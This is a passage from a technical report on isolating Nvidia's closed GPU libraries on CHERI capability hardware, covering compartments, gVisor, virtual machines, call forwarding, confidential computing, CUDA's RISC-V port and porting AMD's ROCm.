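An ordinary build of libcuda has no instructions for using capabilities, but an attacker who can run code inside it can add some and search memory for capabilities to use. The operator can make that search much less useful by denying the compartment's default data capability permission to load other capabilities. Anything the attacker then reads through it arrives without a tag and can't be used as a capability. The wrapper still has to clear the registers before every call.

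### Screening requests with gVisor

Google's gVisor sandbox already runs Nvidia's closed libraries on ordinary servers. It intercepts an application's system calls and handles them in a program called the sentry. The sentry imitates the Linux kernel but runs as a restricted process on the real one.

The sentry can't imitate Nvidia's driver, so it forwards the ioctls. It copies the structure libcuda sent, and everything the structure points to, into its own memory. It replaces the pointers with the addresses of its copies, issues the ioctl to the real driver, and copies the results back. For the 20,000-byte request described earlier, the driver would receive the address of the sentry's copy instead of 1,000,000.

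This works only if the sentry can locate every pointer and determine how much data it points to. According to a comment in gVisor's *nvproxy.go*, those details can change with each driver release, so the proxy accepts only known driver versions. A CHERI compatibility layer would need the same details, and its developers could start from gVisor's published definitions.

The sentry needs code to handle each kind of request, which helps security because it rejects all others. The design document lists 14 ioctls to the main kernel module that a minimal CUDA program needs. One of them is a general control request with its own long list of commands, so the list is less restrictive than it looks.

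Some traffic bypasses the sentry. The sentry can't see the GPU's page faults on memory that the CPU and GPU share, so it has to give the application a direct mapping from the driver. Launches also bypass the sentry. gVisor can't inspect this traffic, but Perot (2023) points out in *Running Stable Diffusion on GPU with gVisor* that it adds no overhead to it, which is one reason gVisor suits AI programs.

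gVisor's developers are frank about what the proxy does not do. Their design document rules out any additional isolation between GPU programs beyond what the driver and hardware provide. Every permitted ioctl still reaches Nvidia's kernel module on the host, so a flaw in the code behind one of them could let an attacker out of the sandbox. The developers could not tell how many of the driver's past flaws their filtering would have blocked, because Nvidia publishes too little about each one. If an attacker took over the sentry itself, Linux's system-call filter could restrict which ioctls it issued but could not check the commands inside them.

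On a CHERI server, gVisor would leave fewer ways to reach flaws in the GPU kernel module, and building the module as pure-capability code would make many of the flaws that stay reachable harder to exploit. But gVisor puts no boundary between libcuda and the AI program, so the program would have to stay ordinary code unless libcuda had its own compartment.

### Moving the driver into a virtual machine

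A virtual machine can isolate the kernel module as well as the libraries. The host gives the virtual machine direct access to the GPU, called passthrough, and the guest operating system loads Nvidia's driver. An attacker who exploits the kernel module then controls the guest's kernel but still has to get past the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines.

Kata Containers' *NVIDIA GPU passthrough and Kata QEMU* describes a version of this approach for Kata, which runs containers inside small virtual machines. The operator still has to match driver and kernel versions. Docker warns that the Nvidia modules for its sandboxes must match the guest's kernel, and that users have to rebuild the bundle after an upgrade.

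The guest on a CHERI server can be ordinary Linux, which is a great advantage because nobody has to port Nvidia's kernel module, write a compatibility layer for its ioctls or wait for a finished pure-capability Linux kernel. But the host needs a hypervisor that supports passthrough on a CHERI processor, and nobody seems to have published a test of one with an Nvidia GPU.

But if PyTorch also runs in the guest, CHERI protects only the host. To get memory safety in the AI program, the operator would run the program on the host as pure-capability code and forward its CUDA calls to the guest or to a separate server. The program links to a small client library, which packs each call into a message. A program at the other end unpacks the message and calls Nvidia's real library. The message format fixes the size of every field, so the two sides can use pointers of different sizes.

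### What forwarding costs

Forwarding was slow in early systems because the program waited for a reply to every call. One sampling step of the image generator Stable Diffusion makes about 18,000 CUDA calls. The table shows how long the program would wait if none of those calls overlapped. The first row assumes two fast switches per call, at the speed Kressel and colleagues measured. The other delays are illustrative.

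| Where Nvidia's library runs | Delay per call | Delay for 18,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid compartment | 0.32 microseconds | 5.8 milliseconds |
| Virtual machine on the same host | 5 microseconds | 90 milliseconds |
| Another server, fast network | 20 microseconds | 0.36 seconds |
| Another server, office network | 200 microseconds | 3.6 seconds |

*Gleam* avoids most of this waiting. Many CUDA functions return only an error code, so the client reports success at once and passes on any error later. The client answers simple queries, such as which GPU is in use, from its own records. When the program needs handles for new objects, the client requests a batch from the server and hands them out one at a time.

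With all optimisations enabled, Stable Diffusion 3 took about 19% longer over Ethernet than on a local GPU, and 53% longer over Wi-Fi. GVirtuS, an early forwarding system without these optimisations, added about 31 times the local running time over Ethernet and 81 times over Wi-Fi. Across Xu and colleagues' tests, *Gleam* was between 1.4 and 24.2 times as fast as earlier systems.

Loading the model was a bigger problem. An 8-billion-parameter Llama language model loaded in 2.19 seconds on a local GPU and 151.97 seconds over the network, which ran at one gigabit per second. Transferring the 14.55 gigabytes of model and working data would take 116 seconds at that speed even with no other delays. A data-center link at 100 gigabits per second could carry the same data in about 1.2 seconds, so the long loading time is a poor guide to forwarding between servers in one building.

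*Gleam* cut the loading time to 9.32 seconds by keeping weights on the GPU server's disk. When a program loads a model again, the client sends a hash of each block, and the server looks up the block it already has. An operator worried about theft should probably leave this feature off, because it stores a lasting copy of the weights on the less protected machine.

Forwarding can also leave the GPU idle. In an early test, the Llama model kept the GPU 96% busy when it ran locally but only 63% busy when one remote client used it. Two remote clients raised that to 92%, but each waited longer for its results. A busy model server might therefore lose less total output than the delays for a single user suggest.

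### CAPIO and the GPU's registers

In all of these arrangements, something has to write to the GPU's MMIO registers. CAPIO, the network-card system described earlier, shows how precisely a CHERI host can control those writes.

Doku and colleagues trust the kernel and assume that an attacker controls the user-space driver. When a driver first attaches to the card, the kernel gives it a sealed capability as an identity token. The driver must present this token with every later request and can't forge another process's. The kernel then returns ordinary capabilities for individual registers, along with a sealed capability for the whole device. The driver can pass the device capability back to the kernel to cancel the mapping but can't use it to access the other registers.

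The card also reads lists of buffers from main memory. Each entry contains a physical address. If a hostile driver could change that address, it could make the card read or overwrite any memory in the machine. The kernel therefore fills in the addresses and lets the driver access only the rest of each entry.

The mechanism needs little code. Doku and colleagues changed about 50 lines of CheriBSD and wrote 416 lines to divide the registers, although the card's kernel component took another 1,200 lines. The 46% gain in network round trips was the best case, without a full network stack; with one, TCP applications gained at most 19%. The advantage also shrank when packets arrived 5 milliseconds or more apart.

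They expect the design to work for other devices that take commands from queues, and they list GPUs among the devices that lack a safe interface for ordinary programs. Nvidia's GPUs don't fit that description very well, because Nvidia already sets aside a block of registers for ordinary programs, and the addresses in a program's GPU commands go through page tables that the driver and firmware control. A program can write its own commands without gaining access to arbitrary physical memory, so the kernel doesn't need to fill in each address as it does for the network card.

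Control over individual registers would still help a recompiled client such as CUDA++'s, but not Nvidia's libcuda, which reaches registers through ordinary addresses. The processor checks those addresses against the compartment's single range. The kernel can choose which pages of registers to place in that range, so it can control access only by page. Sending each register write through the kernel would allow finer checks but would add a kernel call to every launch.

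### What a compromised library could still read

Suppose an attacker can run any code they like inside libcuda. What they can read depends on where the boundary is:

| Arrangement | Within the attacker's reach | Out of reach while the boundary holds |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid compartment that receives copies | Weights, and prompts and results that pass through the GPU | The rest of the program's memory |
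| Hybrid compartment with a widened region | The same, plus everything else in the region | Memory outside the region |
| gVisor | Everything in the AI program's process, and its data on the GPU | Other processes and the host's files |
| Whole AI program in a virtual machine | The same as with gVisor, and the whole guest after an attack on its kernel | The host and other virtual machines |
| Calls forwarded to a virtual machine or server | Weights, prompts and results, plus any stored copies | The AI program's own memory |

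The program could encrypt the weights before passing them to the library, but the GPU has to decrypt them before it can multiply anything by them. The library can then copy the decrypted weights back from GPU memory.

The arrangements differ most in how an attacker who can read the weights could get them out. A hybrid compartment doesn't need network access, nor does a virtual machine or server that only answers CUDA calls. Without network access, the attacker can send data out only through the replies to the AI program. If the GPU picks each token and the wrapper lets only a four-byte token number through in each reply, sending out 140 gigabytes would take 35 billion replies. Many programs copy larger results back to the host, so the operator would have to adapt the model server to enforce this limit.

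gVisor makes such a limit harder to impose, because the library shares a process with the program that answers users over the network. The same is true when the whole AI program runs in a virtual machine.

### What an IOMMU can and cannot stop

The processor's capability checks do not apply when the GPU reads main memory, so every arrangement with a GPU in the host depends on an IOMMU. With passthrough, the hypervisor controls the IOMMU's table of permitted pages, so an attacker who takes over the guest's kernel can't point the GPU at the host's memory. But the GPU can usually reach all of the guest's memory, because the hypervisor doesn't know which parts the driver will need.

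The IOMMU works in whole pages, typically of 4,096 bytes. A 6,000-byte buffer takes up two pages, so the GPU can also read the 2,192 bytes left over, even if the allocator has put a password there. A capability for the buffer would have excluded those bytes. The operator can avoid the exposure by giving GPU buffers pages of their own.

An IOMMU doesn't protect the GPU's own memory, and it can't distinguish a legitimate access to a shared buffer from a malicious one. GPUBreach got past it by corrupting data that the GPU was allowed to write and that the kernel driver trusted. Putting the GPU in a separate server removes the need for an IOMMU between the GPU and the CHERI host, because the two machines share no memory. The CHERI host still has to treat every reply from the server as potentially hostile.

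### Nvidia's confidential computing

Nvidia's confidential computing defends against a different attacker, one who controls the host. It combines a Hopper or later GPU with a processor that can hide a virtual machine's memory from the hypervisor, such as an Intel chip with TDX or an AMD chip with SEV-SNP. The GPU blocks the host from reading GPU memory. The driver in the guest and the GPU agree on keys and encrypt the data they exchange.

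Before sending any weights to the GPU, the guest can ask it for a signed report of its identity and firmware. The model's owner can check that report and a similar one from the processor, and release the key to the weights only if both pass. The weights can then be stored encrypted on the host's disk, where a dishonest administrator can't easily read them.

Confidential computing protects the weights from the host, but the guest's software is inside the protected area. libcuda and Nvidia's kernel module handle the weights after the guest decrypts them, so an attacker who compromises either one can still read them. A hybrid compartment protects the host program from Nvidia's binaries but does nothing about a dishonest administrator.

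Combining CHERI with confidential computing would make sense, but no current processor supports both. Morello implements version 8.2 of the Arm architecture, and Arm introduced its own confidential computing with version 9. Nvidia also supports only particular combinations of software. For containers, Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* specifies the guest's kernel (6.18.5) and a patched QEMU hypervisor, among other components. A CHERI host would fall well outside that list.

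An operator could instead split the work between two machines. An Intel or AMD server would run the model and Nvidia's libraries in a confidential virtual machine. A CHERI machine would handle connections from users, hold the key to the weights, and release that key only after checking the server's reports. Nvidia's list already includes a protocol for key brokers, the services that release secrets in this way. A key broker is much smaller than a GPU driver and needs no Nvidia binaries, so the operator could recompile all of it for CHERI.

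## CUDA's port to RISC-V: a new host processor with Nvidia's consent

The ports, replacements and sandboxes described so far all try to work without Nvidia's help. Since 2025, Nvidia itself has been porting CUDA to a new family of host processors, RISC-V, with access to all the source code. RISC-V is also the basis of both 64-bit CHERI designs that could be developed into server chips.

### From announcement to working server

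Nvidia vice-president Frans Sijstermans announced the port at a RISC-V summit in Shanghai in July 2025. Cao's *Nvidia to support RISC-V processors* (2025) reported that RISC-V chips could then serve as the main processor in Nvidia systems. XPU.pub's *Cuda Comes to RISC-V Hosts, Not Devices* (2025) explains that the RISC-V chip replaces only the x86 or Arm processor beside the GPU. This corrects some observers, who took the news to mean that CUDA programs would run on RISC-V accelerators instead of Nvidia's GPUs.

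Nvidia soon clarified that it had set no release date. According to RISC-V International's *Nvidia to bring CUDA platform support to the RISC-V* (2025), completion depended partly on data-center-class RISC-V processors becoming available. An attendee who wrote up the summit for RISC-V International found many announcements of suitable processors but no design that had been sent for manufacturing. Meanwhile, Nvidia was working on a small development board from the chip designer SiFive.

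At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, Sijstermans said that Nvidia had at least three suitable processors in its labs, up from none a year earlier (Burke, 2026, *SiFive BigSky Ships the First RISC-V Server*). The next day, 13 months after the Shanghai announcement, SiFive introduced BigSky, a rack-mounted development server, and announced that CUDA was running on it (SiFive, 2026).

BigSky has 32 cores, 256 gigabytes of memory and four ×16 PCI Express connections. According to SiFive's *BigSky SF-2U870* page, it also has room for a double-width GPU card. It runs standard releases of Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux. SiFive builds it in limited quantities, mainly for companies that want to move their software to RISC-V before their own chips are ready. As Burke points out, SiFive published no performance figures, power figures or price, so outsiders cannot judge how it compares with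 an ordinary GPU server. Nvidia is an investor in SiFive, which may have helped SiFive get CUDA early.

Nvidia does not appear to have publicly released RISC-V binaries. Its *Release matrix* lists CUDA 13.4 only for x86-64 and 64-bit Arm. SiFive evidently has a working copy, but it did not say in its announcement whether BigSky's buyers get one.

### What a RISC-V host has to provide

Nvidia first considered the port in 2022. In RISC-V International's *NVIDIA on RVA23* (2025), Sijstermans explains that Nvidia would not have gone ahead without RVA23, a standard list of features for 64-bit RISC-V processors that run full operating systems.

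The list is needed because RISC-V chipmakers start with a small set of basic instructions and choose which extensions to add. If Nvidia compiled libcuda to copy memory with vector instructions, which handle many values at once, the first such copy would raise an illegal-instruction exception on a chip without the vector extension. Nvidia could avoid every optional instruction, but then the library would run slowly even on chips that have them. RVA23 requires the vector and virtual-machine extensions, so Nvidia can compile once and expect the result to run on any chip that complies.

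This matters most for software that users cannot compile, such as CUDA, which had to wait for Nvidia to port it. By contrast, Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, rebuilt roughly 30,000 packages for RVA23 before chips that met the standard existed, according to Burke. It did not have to wait for the original programmers. Slow emulators, however, limited its testing to about 3,000 of the packages.

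The processor also needs a standard way to describe the machine around it. Most servers use ACPI (Advanced Configuration and Power Interface), a set of tables that the firmware gives the operating system at startup. The tables list hardware such as the processors, interrupt controllers and PCI Express connections. Without them, someone might have to write a separate hardware description for each board. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA RISC-V for NVIDIA GPUs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) notes that ACPI gained RISC-V support only in May 2025.

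Other standards cover the rest of the server. RISC-V International's *Server SoC Requirements*, for example, requires chipmakers to support a particular interrupt design, so that one version of Linux can receive a GPU's signals on any compliant chip.

Burke says Nvidia's own additions come to only about two pages. Two of these additions concern PCI Express. One is coherence, which means that the GPU and the processor always see the same contents in main memory. When libcuda writes a command for the GPU, the new data may sit in the processor's cache before it reaches main memory, so a GPU that read main memory directly would get the old contents. On a coherent system, the hardware finds the newer copy in the cache. Otherwise, the driver must write the cached data back before the GPU reads it, and discard stale copies after the GPU writes. A transfer of one mebibyte could require doing this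 for up to 16,384 cache lines of 64 bytes each.

The other addition is peer-to-peer communication, which lets one GPU write directly to another's memory. If the host processor cannot pass this traffic between its slots, the data has to go through main memory. This would slow training most, because the GPUs exchange results at every step.

These conditions describe what Nvidia is prepared to release and support, rather than technical necessities. Nvidia began its work on a board that predates RVA23-class hardware, so at least some of CUDA can be built for hardware below that standard. Because CUDA is closed-source, a chipmaker whose design misses one of the conditions cannot adapt CUDA to fit and has to change the chip instead.

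A processor that connects to the GPU through NVLink has to meet further conditions. Nvidia licenses this connection as NVLink Fusion and lists SiFive among its partners. According to ServeTheHome, the processor needs Nvidia's chip-to-chip link and about 88 PCI Express lanes. BigSky has 64 lanes, and SiFive plans to add NVLink Fusion to later platforms.

### Earlier ports to Arm and IBM Power

Nvidia has moved CUDA to other host processors before, each time with a clear commercial reason. It first supported Arm in 2013, when it was selling its own Arm chips for phones, tablets and cars. It added support for 64-bit Arm servers in 2014, and its *Minimum Requirements* page still lists two early server chips from other companies, X-Gene and ThunderX, alongside Nvidia's Grace.

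The full set of libraries for Arm servers took longer. Nvidia promised it in June 2019, when supercomputing centers in Europe and Japan were turning to Arm, and supported Arm servers in the general release of CUDA 11 about a year later. Nvidia has since built its own Arm server processors, which gives it a strong reason to maintain the port. Support for Windows on Arm arrived only with CUDA 13.4 in 2026, according to Nvidia.

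The IBM port began as a partnership. IBM wanted GPUs for its Power servers, and Nvidia wanted a host processor that did not come from Intel, which was then selling a competing accelerator. The companies announced the work in November 2013. A year later, the US Department of Energy chose their technology for two supercomputers, Summit and Sierra, in contracts worth $325 million. Summit used more than 27,000 Nvidia GPUs.

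| Host | Main demand | Announced | General release | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Power | IBM, then US government laboratories | November 2013 | March 2015 (CUDA 7) | About 16 months |
| Arm servers, full libraries | Supercomputing centers and Arm chipmakers | June 2019 | Mid-2020 (CUDA 11) | About a year |
| RISC-V | RISC-V chipmakers and their customers | July 2025 | Not yet, it appears | More than 16 months so far |

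The Arm figure understates the work behind that port, because Nvidia had already supported Arm in some form for six years. Even so, the table suggests that Nvidia can move CUDA to a new processor family in a year or two once servers exist and customers want them.

Nvidia can also drop a port, as it did with IBM's Power. NVIDIA's *Installation Guide for Linux* (2026) covers only x86-64 and 64-bit Arm, though its table of supported compilers still has a column for IBM's, with "No" in every row. Owners of Power servers can't port current versions of CUDA themselves because they don't have the source code. A buyer who persuaded Nvidia to support CHERI would face the same risk.

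### Running ordinary RISC-V binaries on a CHERI chip

The RISC-V release of CUDA will presumably consist of ordinary binaries with 64-bit pointers. A CHERI chip's ability to run them depends on whether its designers include the optional hybrid extension, which the draft RISC-V specification for CHERI separates from the pure-capability design. Early drafts call this extension Zcherihybrid.

Suppose an ordinary binary puts the number 5,000 in a register and then loads a value from that address. On a pure-capability chip without the extension, the load instruction requires a capability in the register. A plain number has no validity tag, so the processor raises an exception, and the program would probably crash within its first few instructions. With the extension, a mode setting makes the processor treat the number as a 64-bit address and check it against the default data capability. The binary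 then runs as it would on any other RISC-V chip.

Small chips can reasonably omit the extension. CHERIoT, the design behind the ICENI microcontroller, has no hybrid mode, because its users are expected to compile everything they run. A server chip without the extension could run CUDA's ordinary binaries only by emulating another processor in software.

Besides the extension, the chip would need the coherent PCI Express connection and the rest of RVA23, including the vector instructions that Nvidia's compiler is likely to use. Its operating system would need ordinary system libraries alongside the pure-capability ones, as CheriBSD has.

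On a CHERI chip, coherence must also extend to capability tags. When the GPU overwrites a capability, the hardware must clear the tag on any copy in the processor's cache as well as the one in main memory, or a hostile GPU program could forge a capability. Nvidia's two pages of requirements would not cover this, so the chip's designers would have to ensure it themselves.

If all of this worked, an operator could run Nvidia's RISC-V libraries as hybrid code and confine them as already described for Arm binaries. The protection would be no better than Morello could offer in principle with the Arm version of libcuda, but the RISC-V port would add a path to faster hardware. Nvidia would probably also publish a RISC-V version of its kernel modules, which would spare a CHERI team from writing the parts that deal with RISC-V caches and page tables.

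### What a pure-capability release would add

To protect memory inside libcuda, Nvidia would have to compile a separate pure-capability version, which would differ from the ordinary RISC-V release in several ways:

| | Ordinary RISC-V release | Pure-capability release |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a pointer | 8 bytes | 16 bytes |
| Can pure-capability PyTorch call it directly? | No, it needs a wrapper or forwarding | Yes |
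| Bounds checks on objects inside libcuda | No | Yes |
| Requests to the kernel module | Ordinary addresses | Capabilities |
| Nvidia's extra work after the RISC-V port | None | A separate build, with its own tests and support |

Nvidia's programmers would have some routine work to do, finding and fixing code that stores pointers in integers, as other teams have done. They would have a great advantage over anyone working from the published modules, because they could change the library, the kernel module and the firmware together.

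CUDA raises a harder design problem because its programs contain code for two processors, whose pointers would now differ in size. Nvidia's compiler would have to either convert pointers inside structures at each launch, or reject such structures and make programmers use 64-bit integers instead.

Nvidia would also have to decide what cudaMalloc returns. The function reserves GPU memory and gives the program a pointer to it, but on most systems the processor cannot use that pointer to read the memory. The simplest choice is an untagged capability, which holds the address but causes an exception if code on the processor dereferences it, a common beginner's mistake. cudaMallocManaged reserves memory that the processor and GPU share, so it would have to return a tagged capability with correct bounds.

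The surrounding tools would also need work. Nvidia supports CUDA only on operating systems it has tested with each release, because CUDA depends closely on the host's compiler and C libraries. The May 2026 guide lists 24 Linux releases for x86-64 and 11 for Arm. None is a pure-capability system, and no company sells a pure-capability Linux distribution for servers. On Linux, Nvidia also supports only GCC's C++ standard library, while CHERI's main compiler is a modified Clang, which CheriBSD pairs with a different library.

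A pure-capability build would therefore take Nvidia more work than one would expect from the small line counts in other CHERI ports, but still far less than it would take anyone else.

### Why Nvidia has little reason to do it

Neither ServeTheHome's account of Nvidia's requirements for RISC-V hosts nor Sijstermans's interview with RISC-V International mentions CHERI. This is weak evidence about Nvidia's opinion of CHERI, because both were about getting ordinary RISC-V servers to run CUDA at all. Nvidia does care about memory safety in some of its own code, and has adopted SPARK, a programming language whose tools can prove that certain errors cannot occur, for parts of its security-critical firmware. SPARK needs no special processor, so Nvidia can use it without waiting for anyone else.

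Sijstermans gave a commercial reason for supporting RISC-V, saying that CUDA is Nvidia's core product and "we want to support it on any CPU". If a server maker chooses RISC-V and CUDA does not run on it, Nvidia may lose the GPU sale. XPU.pub expects Chinese companies in particular to develop RISC-V server processors as China reduces its dependence on Western technology.

The same reasoning counts against CHERI for now. Suppose, for illustration, that the port needed 80 engineers at $250,000 each, or $20 million a year, and that Nvidia made $20,000 on each GPU. The port would pay for itself if it led to 1,000 extra GPU sales a year, a small order for a large AI company. But a bank that would otherwise have put the same 1,000 GPUs in ordinary servers gives Nvidia no reason to spend the money, however much the bank likes CHERI. At present every such buyer would end up with ordinary servers,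 because there are no CHERI servers to buy.

Nvidia might also reasonably object to the upkeep. It switched to its open kernel modules partly to avoid testing three versions of the driver, and a pure-capability build would add another. That build would also expose bugs, because a library that harmlessly reads a few bytes past a buffer on today's servers would crash on a CHERI server. Fixing these bugs would improve the library for everyone, but Nvidia would have to pay people to handle customers' crash reports.

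### What large buyers and governments could do

A large customer can get CUDA onto another host processor by ordering machines that need it. The Department of Energy did this for Power with the Summit and Sierra contracts, without having to persuade Nvidia that Power processors had a great future. A government that wanted capability-protected AI servers could write a similar contract requiring pure-capability versions of libcuda and the main mathematics libraries.

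Such a contract should also cover what happens afterwards, given how the Power port ended. The buyer could require support for the life of the machines. It could also ask Nvidia to deposit the source code with a third party, which would release it to the buyer if support stopped. The deposit would have to include Nvidia's build tools and test programs, because the source code would be of limited use without them. The buyer would also need Nvidia to keep signing new versions of the firmware.

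Buyers could ask for less than a full port and still gain a good deal. Nvidia could promise to keep the layout of its ioctls stable for several years, or document which registers and firmware messages can change the GPU's access to memory. It could also license libcuda's source to one trusted company, which would compile and test the pure-capability version at the buyers' expense. This last option seems the most promising because it deals with Nvidia's two strongest objections, by keeping the code from the public and sparing Nvidia most of the work.

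Hardware has to come first, though. RISC-V server makers got CUDA after they had agreed on a standard and begun to build chips, and Nvidia was asking for boards long before it could offer software. Governments are better placed to help with hardware than with CUDA itself. Britain has already paid for part of Morello's development, and the White House's cyber office named CHERI in a 2024 report as one hardware approach to memory safety. Funding a CHERI server chip that also met RVA23 would give Nvidia a platform to port CUDA to, but would not oblige it to do so.

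Regulation might also change Nvidia's incentives, but more slowly. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main obligations are due to apply from December 2027, makes manufacturers responsible for handling security flaws in products with digital components. It does not require capability hardware, but if flaws in closed libraries became expensive for vendors, a build that stopped many of those flaws from being exploited would be more attractive to them.

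The big cloud companies are the buyers with the most influence, and some have their own interest in capability hardware. Microsoft, one of Nvidia's largest customers, began the CHERIoT project. A cloud company that designed a CHERI host processor could make Nvidia's support a condition of a large GPU order. It would also need a credible alternative, since Nvidia knows how hard it is to leave CUDA. RISC-V now has at least the beginning of one. About three weeks after SiFive showed CUDA on BigSky, ServerNews' *SiFive и AMD займутся оптимизацией ROCm для RISC-V* (2026) reported that AMD's GPU software was running on the same server.

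## AMD's ROCm: a GPU stack with published host software

AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, publishes the source code for almost all the host software in ROCm, its equivalent of CUDA. An operator who bought AMD's GPUs could therefore recompile the libraries that handle a model's weights, which nobody outside Nvidia can do with libcuda or cuBLAS. That would remove most of the barrier created by closed host software, but the operator would still depend on AMD's firmware and have to port existing AI programs from CUDA.

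### What AMD publishes and what it keeps

| Layer | Nvidia | AMD | AMD's source published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics libraries | cuBLAS, cuSOLVER | hipBLASLt, rocSOLVER | Yes |
| Communication library | NCCL | RCCL | Yes |
| Compiler | nvcc | A modified version of LLVM | Yes |
| Runtime | CUDA runtime | HIP | Yes |
| User-space driver | libcuda | ROCr | Yes |
| Kernel driver | Separate modules | amdgpu, part of Linux | Yes |
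| Firmware | GSP firmware | Firmware for several control processors | No |

amdgpu includes a component named amdkfd, which handles requests from computing programs. Because amdgpu is part of Linux, its interface has to stay compatible with older programs. A CHERI team could usually upgrade ROCm's libraries without rebuilding the driver to match. AMD also releases its driver changes in small batches, according to Phoronix's *Updated AMD GPU Firmware Blobs Land In Linux-Firmware.Git*, and these are easier to merge into a modified driver than Nvidia's large snapshots.

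Nvidia released NCCL under a licence that lets anyone modify it, so AMD was able to adapt the code to its own GPUs as RCCL. Debian's licence file for RCCL lists both companies as copyright holders. AMD has already detached the library from CUDA by replacing calls to the CUDA runtime with calls to HIP. A porter could recompile RCCL and everything beneath it on the host.

AMD's firmware is closed. In *amdgpu*, AMD engineer Deucher (2025) replaced the binary firmware files for one GPU's security processor and identified their source only by a reference number in AMD's internal repository. As with Nvidia's firmware, outsiders can't run their own version, because the security processor checks AMD's signature on the firmware it loads.

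Under pressure from tiny corp, which had complained about faults in the firmware that schedules work on the Radeon RX 7900 XTX, AMD published 54 pages of documentation for the firmware in May 2024. Phoronix's *AMD Publishes Micro Engine Scheduler "MES" Firmware Documentation* reported that the firmware's source code was still in legal review.

### Adapting the kernel driver

Nobody appears to have published an attempt to run an AMD GPU on Morello or any other CHERI machine. Even Morello's built-in Mali GPU had no working open-source version of OpenCL, a standard for general computing on GPUs, so Metzger and colleagues rewrote their computing benchmarks by hand for a graphics interface. Porting ROCm to a CHERI machine would take far more work.

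Some of the groundwork exists on Linux. Haitzler (2023), an engineer at Arm, described adapting DRM, the shared GPU code that amdgpu also uses, so that pure-capability programs could call it on Morello. DRM's requests store pointers as 64-bit integers, which are too small for capabilities, so Haitzler widened those fields. The request that lists the machine's display hardware, which contains four pointers and eight 32-bit numbers, grew from 64 bytes to 96.

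Existing Arm programs kept working after this change. A reviewer had expected them to break because an ioctl's number includes the size of its structure, but DRM doesn't use the size to select which function to run. It uses the size afterward to determine how much data to copy. With some extra code to read the old layout, the same kernel could handle both ordinary and pure-capability programs.

The patches that Haitzler (2024) posted the following April added 458 lines and removed 146 across 16 files. They passed all the tests for libdrm, the library through which programs usually reach DRM. ROCr uses libdrm too, so a ROCm port could build on this work. But the patches don't change AMD's driver, and amdkfd has its own ioctls that somebody would have to convert.

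amdgpu is also enormous. It is probably the Linux GPU driver of more than three million lines that Metzger and colleagues mention. At the change rates from earlier ports, a driver of three million lines would need between 780 changed lines (the desktop rate) and 42,000 (the older FreeBSD kernel rate). The upper figure is probably much too high, as it was for Nvidia's modules.

A team that also wanted to confine the driver, as Metzger and colleagues did with Panfrost, could start from AMD's published page-table code. But amdgpu also sends the scheduling firmware the location of each process's page tables, so the trusted component would have to check those messages, as it would with Nvidia's GSP. The format of these messages is at least visible in the driver's source.

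### What a port to FreeBSD shows

CheriBSD is the most mature operating system for pure-capability code, but its parent, FreeBSD, did not support ROCm in July 2026. According to FreeBSD's *DRM drivers*, the project's developers port AMD's graphics driver, amdgpu, from Linux themselves, while Nvidia supplies its own driver for FreeBSD. The developers finished the port from Linux 6.12 in 2026, but it lacked the part for computing, and FreeBSD still listed instabilities in amdgpu.

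*ROCm support on FreeBSD* (Adhikari, 2026) describes a port funded by the FreeBSD Foundation. The compiler needed only about three changed lines, and AMD accepted the change within about two days, according to Adhikari's blog post *Upstreaming compiler fixes and working on drm-kmod!* (2026). The ROCr runtime needed about 1,542 changed lines before it would build (Adhikari, *Getting rocr-runtime to compile, and being able to debug it*).

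Porting the driver took more improvisation. In *Locked, and Loaded!* (2026), Adhikari describes copying amdkfd's files from Linux 6.12 and replacing the Linux functions that FreeBSD lacks. By 22 August, after about four months, the compiler, runtime and driver built from source and the driver started, but GPU programs did not yet run (*Time Skip Arc, or something* (2026)). The port supported only RDNA 3, a generation of consumer GPUs, and did not support machines with several GPUs. Supporting AMD's data-center cards would require adapting more of the driver.

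This is impressive progress for one developer, and it did not require AMD's permission. But it is a port to ordinary FreeBSD, and CHERI would add more problems. For example, amdkfd sometimes has to check how far a program has filled its command queue, which is recorded in the program's memory. The kernel thread that does the check belongs to no program, so on Linux it temporarily adopts the program's address space. In the FreeBSD port, Adhikari had to switch address spaces manually. On CHERI, that would not be enough, because the thread would have an address but no capability for it. The driver would have to save a capability when the program created the queue.

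Support for processors other than x86 is uneven. In the forum thread *Nasty AMDGPU initialization failure on kernel 6.12.15*, a user of an Arm server complained that AMD wrote amdgpu with x86 in mind and that any release might break it on Arm. The same user found Nvidia's Arm drivers more reliable, though another reported no trouble with an AMD card. Phoronix's *SiFive Gets Newer AMD Radeon GPUs Working On RISC-V* reports that newer Radeon cards failed on RISC-V until SiFive fixed amdgpu's display code. SiFive could make that repair itself because the source is published, but publishing the source doesn't commit AMD to testing on the processors a CHERI operator would use.

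### Rebuilding the runtime and compiler

To launch a GPU program, ROCr writes a 64-byte packet into a queue that the GPU reads directly. A public standard called HSA sets the packet's layout, and its C header declares one field as an ordinary pointer. A pure-capability compiler would therefore rearrange the packet:

| Field | Ordinary build | Pure-capability build |
|---|---|---|
| Settings and sizes | Bytes 0–31 | Bytes 0–31 |
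| Location of the GPU program | Bytes 32–39 | Bytes 32–39 |
| Padding | None | Bytes 40–47 |
| Pointer to the program's arguments | Bytes 40–47 | Bytes 48–63 |
| Reserved | Bytes 48–55 | Bytes 64–71 |
| Completion signal | Bytes 56–63 | Bytes 72–79 |
| Total | 64 bytes | 80 bytes |

The GPU would try to read the arguments at byte 40, which would contain padding. Declaring the pointer as a 64-bit integer fixes this, since the GPU needs only the address.

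The completion signal, which the GPU updates when the program finishes, is harder to port. Its field is already a 64-bit integer, so the size stays the same, but ROCr stores the address of an object in host memory there. When the application waits for the signal, ROCr converts the integer back into a pointer, which would have no tag on CHERI. A porter could use a table to map each signal's number to a capability, but would first have to find every place where ROCr relies on such conversions.

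GPU writes to memory have to clear capability tags. Suppose a 64-byte cache line holds a counter that the GPU updates and, 16 bytes further on, a capability that the host needs. The capability keeps its tag if the hardware writes only the counter, but if the hardware writes back the whole line, the capability may lose its tag even though its value hasn't changed. Host software should therefore keep its capabilities in private memory and put only plain addresses or index numbers in shared memory. With ROCm, anyone can reorganise the runtime this way.

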